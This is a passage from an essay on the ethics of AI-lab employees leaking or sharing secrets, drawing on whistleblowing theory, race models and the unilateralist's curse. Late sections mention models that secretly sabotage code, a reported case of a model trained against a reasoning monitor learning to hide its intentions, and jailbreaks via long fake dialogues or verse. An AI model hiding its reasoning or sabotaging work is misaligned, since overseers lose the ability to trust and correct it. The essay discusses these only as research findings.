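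A resignation sends a message only if people know the reason for it. Rotblat's departure put no pressure on anyone, because the intelligence chief had made him hide his reason. OpenAI's old exit agreements had much the same effect on researchers who signed them.

Hirschman also pointed out that leaving an organisation does not always free a person from the harm it does. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but Rotblat had to live in a world with nuclear weapons whether or not he worked on them. This is an argument for staying and objecting, but it is also convenient for people who want to keep their jobs. Hirschman was scathing about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private and did not resign.

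Hirschman first treated exit as usually requiring no sacrifice and voice as requiring one. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he argued that he had underrated voice, because in some situations the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit. At AI labs, exit can be the costly option. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, by contrast, may have enjoyed taking a stand alongside a thousand others.

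In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. She says whistleblowing involves dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation, and that each brings a duty. Whistleblowers must get the facts right when they dissent. Because going outside the organisation breaches loyalty, they should try internal channels first unless those are useless or there is no time. They must also be fair to those they accuse, because an accusation can ruin people.

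Szilard dissented, but he accused nobody of wrongdoing and stayed inside the chain of command. Hall and Fuchs breached the project's trust more seriously than anyone else, but they alerted neither the public nor their colleagues. On Bok's account they were therefore not whistleblowers, even if their motives were good. A researcher who secretly sends a method to a competitor isn't one either, since nobody outside the two companies learns that anything is wrong.

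Ronald Duska, another philosopher, argues that there is no loyalty to breach because a company is not the sort of thing to which anyone can owe loyalty, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 summary* of a business-ethics textbook. Loyalty, in his view, involves a readiness to make sacrifices without expecting a reward. Friends and families can have that kind of relationship, but a business employs people to make a profit and will dismiss them when that is more profitable. At-will employment supports his argument, since a company that can dismiss an engineer at any time has little right to demand her devotion.

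Even if Duska is right that no one can be loyal to a corporation, employees still have duties to other people. An engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement has made a promise, and her colleagues rely on her to keep it. This duty is weaker than loyalty, because few people think a promise to keep a secret binds a person to help conceal a serious crime.

Robert Larmer, a Canadian philosopher, replies to Duska that employees can be loyal to a company. In his view, loyalty means caring about the company's real good, so reporting its wrongdoing can be a loyal act. This describes many AI researchers quite well, since they joined companies that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. It is less useful for deciding whether to disclose something, because Fuchs could also have claimed loyalty to the alliance against Hitler.

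### When disclosure is permitted or required

In the early 1980s, the business ethicist Richard De George worked out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing, with the Ford Pinto in mind. The car's fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may go public if the first three conditions below hold, and must if all five do.

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public or to employees.
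2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success worth the risk to her.

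Kokotajlo made public both the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements and his view that the company was developing AI recklessly. De George's conditions lead to different conclusions about the two disclosures.

The evidence about the exit agreements was excellent because Vox could print the contracts. Going public also worked, though Kokotajlo could not have known that it would. He had told the company that he thought the policy unethical, but there is no public record that he took it to the board, so he may not have exhausted the internal channels. The first condition is harder to meet, because a former employee's silence injures nobody unless it hides something dangerous. De George wrote his test for cars that catch fire, and it has no obvious place for a policy that stops people from finding out about dangers. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that Kokotajlo should have kept the terms to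 himself.

Kokotajlo's warning about recklessness concerns a harm that would be serious enough if it happened. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman the previous year to put more effort into safety, and that little had changed, which partly meets the second and third conditions. But he had no document that would have convinced an impartial observer that OpenAI would cause a catastrophe, and his confidentiality agreement stopped him from publishing much of what he did know. The warning was probably permissible if "will do serious harm" includes a serious risk of harm. It was not obligatory, especially given what he expected to lose by making it.

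De George's evidence condition is awkward to apply at an AI lab, because an employee who has no documents has no duty to speak, and the company can therefore remove that duty by keeping documents from its staff. Employees who do collect evidence appear in the logs to be stealing it.

Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering, objected to this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Many whistleblowers prevent no harm, either because it has already happened or because nobody listens, and De George's theory does not easily explain why they should have spoken. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. A person must disclose what she has learned through her work, even if she does not expect to succeed, when she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes, justifiably and correctly, that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will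 contribute to the wrong unless she speaks.

His theory explains why Szilard, who had helped to start the project, might have had a stronger duty to speak than a clerk who learned of it by accident. At a lab, the heaviest duty falls on the people who train the model and write the public claims about its safety. Kokotajlo's duty is weaker under this theory because he stopped contributing when he left, although a company may keep using a former employee's research to reassure the public.

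Davis's conditions are hard to apply when the alleged wrong is taking a risk. A company that believes its model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster may be doing something terrible or defensible, depending on what would happen if it stopped. Employees who agree on the 3% can still disagree about what would happen. Bok, De George and Davis also have in mind a disclosure to the public or to someone acting for it, so none of them had to consider an employee who tells a competitor.

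### The case for telling a rival

Cécile Fabre comes closer to that question in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), a book on the ethics of espionage. She argues that spying is justified only to stop violations of people's fundamental rights, or serious risks of them. It must also be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and do less harm than it prevents. Under these conditions, even a citizen who passes secrets to a foreign power may be justified, and can sometimes have a duty to pass them. A German official who gave the Allies the plans for a massacre would be a clear example.

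Hall meets few of Fabre's conditions. If the rumour about Groves had reached him, he had some reason to fear an American attack on the Soviet Union, but one general's remark is weak evidence of a government's intentions. He passed the information to a dictatorship that was itself violating fundamental rights on an enormous scale. Given his view of the danger, telling the Soviets that the project existed might have been proportionate, but giving them the working design of a plutonium bomb went far beyond a warning.

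A modern employee could have a better argument. Suppose one lab is a year ahead and its newest model can break into almost any computer system. Its leaders answer to nobody in practice, because the officials who should supervise them depend on the model too. Nothing illegal has happened yet. One of the lab's engineers reasons that a second lab with the same ability could detect and defend against abuse. She also believes that by the time anyone can prove abuse, the leaders will be too powerful to stop. She gives the training method to the second lab, taking no money and expecting to go to prison.

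This argument is serious because people have good reason to fear unchecked power, and waiting for proof can mean waiting too long. Hall's defenders can add that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union acquired one. Gusterson quotes a Russian weapons designer who said he could finally sleep after the first Soviet test, because "we were safe from the Americans".

But for four years the United States had the monopoly that Hall feared, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Perhaps it would have attacked in 1950, with more bombs, but the spying sped up the Soviet bomb by only about two years, so neither its benefits nor its harms can be as large as people sometimes claim. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and historians disagree about whether having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the war. Nobody can rerun the history without the spying,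 and the engineer has a similar problem, because she would be taking an irreversible step based on a forecast that might be impossible to verify even in hindsight.

Fabre's necessity condition is also harder to meet than it looks. If the lab's leaders are planning an abuse, the insider could stop them by giving evidence of the plan to a court, a legislator or a newspaper. Giving a rival lab the training method would not expose anybody. It makes sense only if the monopoly itself is the danger and every official and journalist is powerless, and in those circumstances it is hard to see why the rival would be more trustworthy than the first lab.

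### What a leak does to a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe another drawback in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

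The model also includes enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and their enmity, *e*, is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.5. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.45 (half of 0.9), so it races. If the leader chooses 0.8, both options are worth 0.4 to the other team, and it has no reason to race. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to race is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

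Now suppose that someone leaks a training method and the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster before the leak (lead 0.4) | Chance of disaster after the leak (lead 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |

These figures illustrate that a leader can give up some of a comfortable lead for more safety, and that whoever closes the gap takes this option away. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure safety or enmity on such a scale. If the leaked method lets new teams join the race, the danger can grow further, since in the model more teams usually mean less safety.

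The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. In one case, two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages about 67%. Teams that discover they are close cut their safety almost to nothing, and the extra caution of teams with a big lead does not offset this. So an insider could make the race more dangerous by revealing only how well her lab's next model performs, and nothing about how it works.

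Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed answer in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. They instead varied how decisive the race is, from races where a small lead only slightly improves a team's odds to races where it makes victory nearly certain. Rivals who learn they are far apart can relax, but those who learn they are close race harder. In their model, making every team's capability public, rather than known only to that team, made the race safer unless it was highly decisive.

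The later model is probably more realistic. The leading AI labs have overtaken one another several times, which suggests small leads have not been decisive so far. But the engineer who makes the monopoly argument believes her lab is about to win for good. If she is right, the race is highly decisive, and the later model supports the same warning as the earlier one.

Neither model completely refutes her. Both count only disasters that the technology causes, and in both a safe victory is harmless to the public whoever wins. She fears that the winner will use a perfectly safe AI to dominate everyone else. Someone who thinks that outcome is much more likely than an accident could accept a more dangerous race to avoid it. But she would need to be confident about both probabilities, and she would be choosing for people who have had no say.

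### The unilateralist's curse

She would also have to consider how many other people could have made the same decision. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the person who judges the step most favourably decides for everyone.

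Suppose a leak would do harm, and 20 insiders are able to make it. Each thinks carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 64%. With five insiders it would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%.

In practice, insiders' judgements are not independent, because they read the same documents and talk to each other. They tend to be right or wrong together, which usually lowers the figure. But at least two scientists at Los Alamos separately decided to give the Soviets the same design, while thousands of others on the project did not. An insider who finds that only she favours a leak should treat the others' restraint as evidence against leaking, at least if they know what she knows.

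Consulting a second person greatly reduces the risk of a wrongful leak. Suppose each of the 20 would leak only if an independent adviser agreed, and the advisers also have a 5% chance of making this mistake. Each insider's chance of a wrongful leak falls to 0.25%, and the chance that anyone leaks wrongly falls from 64% to about 5%. A lawyer bound by confidentiality can be that adviser, whereas Hall and Fuchs could ask only people who wanted the secrets.

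The same arithmetic supports ordinary whistleblowing. If a company is hiding a real danger and each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that someone will. If a report to a regulator turns out to be mistaken, officials lose some time and can close the case, whereas a training method leaked to a competitor by mistake can't be taken back. So it makes sense for the law to let one person acting alone start an investigation but not give away capabilities.

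### Sharing safety findings

The case for telling a rival is strongest when the secret would make the rival's models safer. Suppose Lena's lab has found a cheap way to catch a model that secretly sabotages the code it writes. The company uses the method on its own models but will not publish it, because customers pay more for models they can trust. Other labs' models write code for hospitals and power companies, and the people who depend on those services did not choose the model. Lena could protect them by sending a file describing the method to a friend at another lab.

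In the race model, a method like this lets a lab reach a given level of safety with less loss of speed, and it need not narrow the gap in capability. The rival could use it to run safer models, or keep the same level of risk and move faster, but some benefit to the public seems likely, so this is a much better argument than Hall's.

Passing on a safety method can still go wrong, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of safety research and became a standard way to turn a raw model into a product. A safety method can also do harm if it is used carelessly. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) reports that a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions and go on misbehaving. A lab that received Lena's method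 without her team's warnings might make the same mistake.

A practical way to tell a safety finding from a capability secret is to ask what the least careful recipient could build with it. "This kind of safeguard fails when the request is in verse" helps other labs fix their models, though it also helps attackers until they do. "Our model became able to plan cyberattacks after we trained it this way" is a warning that also reveals how to produce the ability. The training method can often be left out, because other labs mainly need to know that the ability has appeared and how to test for it.

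Labs already share findings like these lawfully, most simply by publishing them. When Anthropic found in 2024 that a very long prompt full of fake dialogues could weaken a model's safeguards, it told competing labs in confidence before publishing, so they had time to respond. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can test several companies' models and find weaknesses that no single company would notice.

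Labs can share findings that are too sensitive to publish through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. But the companies decide what to share. Outsiders can't easily check whether a member is withholding a finding that would drive away customers, and a lab that values its reputation for safety has a reason to withhold one.

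All these routes except a report to the government need the employer's consent. Lena can improve her chances of getting it by proposing a version without the commercially valuable details, or by asking the company to license the method cheaply. Labs could also agree in advance that staff may share certain kinds of findings, such as a new way around common safeguards, unless a reviewer objects within two weeks. A manager would then have to give a reason for secrecy, and a second person would still check the researcher's judgement.

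If the company refuses, Lena may say in public that labs should share methods for catching sabotage, as long as she does not describe hers. She can also resign and work on the problem somewhere that publishes its research, without using her old lab's results. That could take a year, and people might be hurt in the meantime. If she had good evidence that another lab's model was about to cause deaths, and no official would act, it would be hard to blame her for sending that lab a short warning, which would rarely need to include the method.
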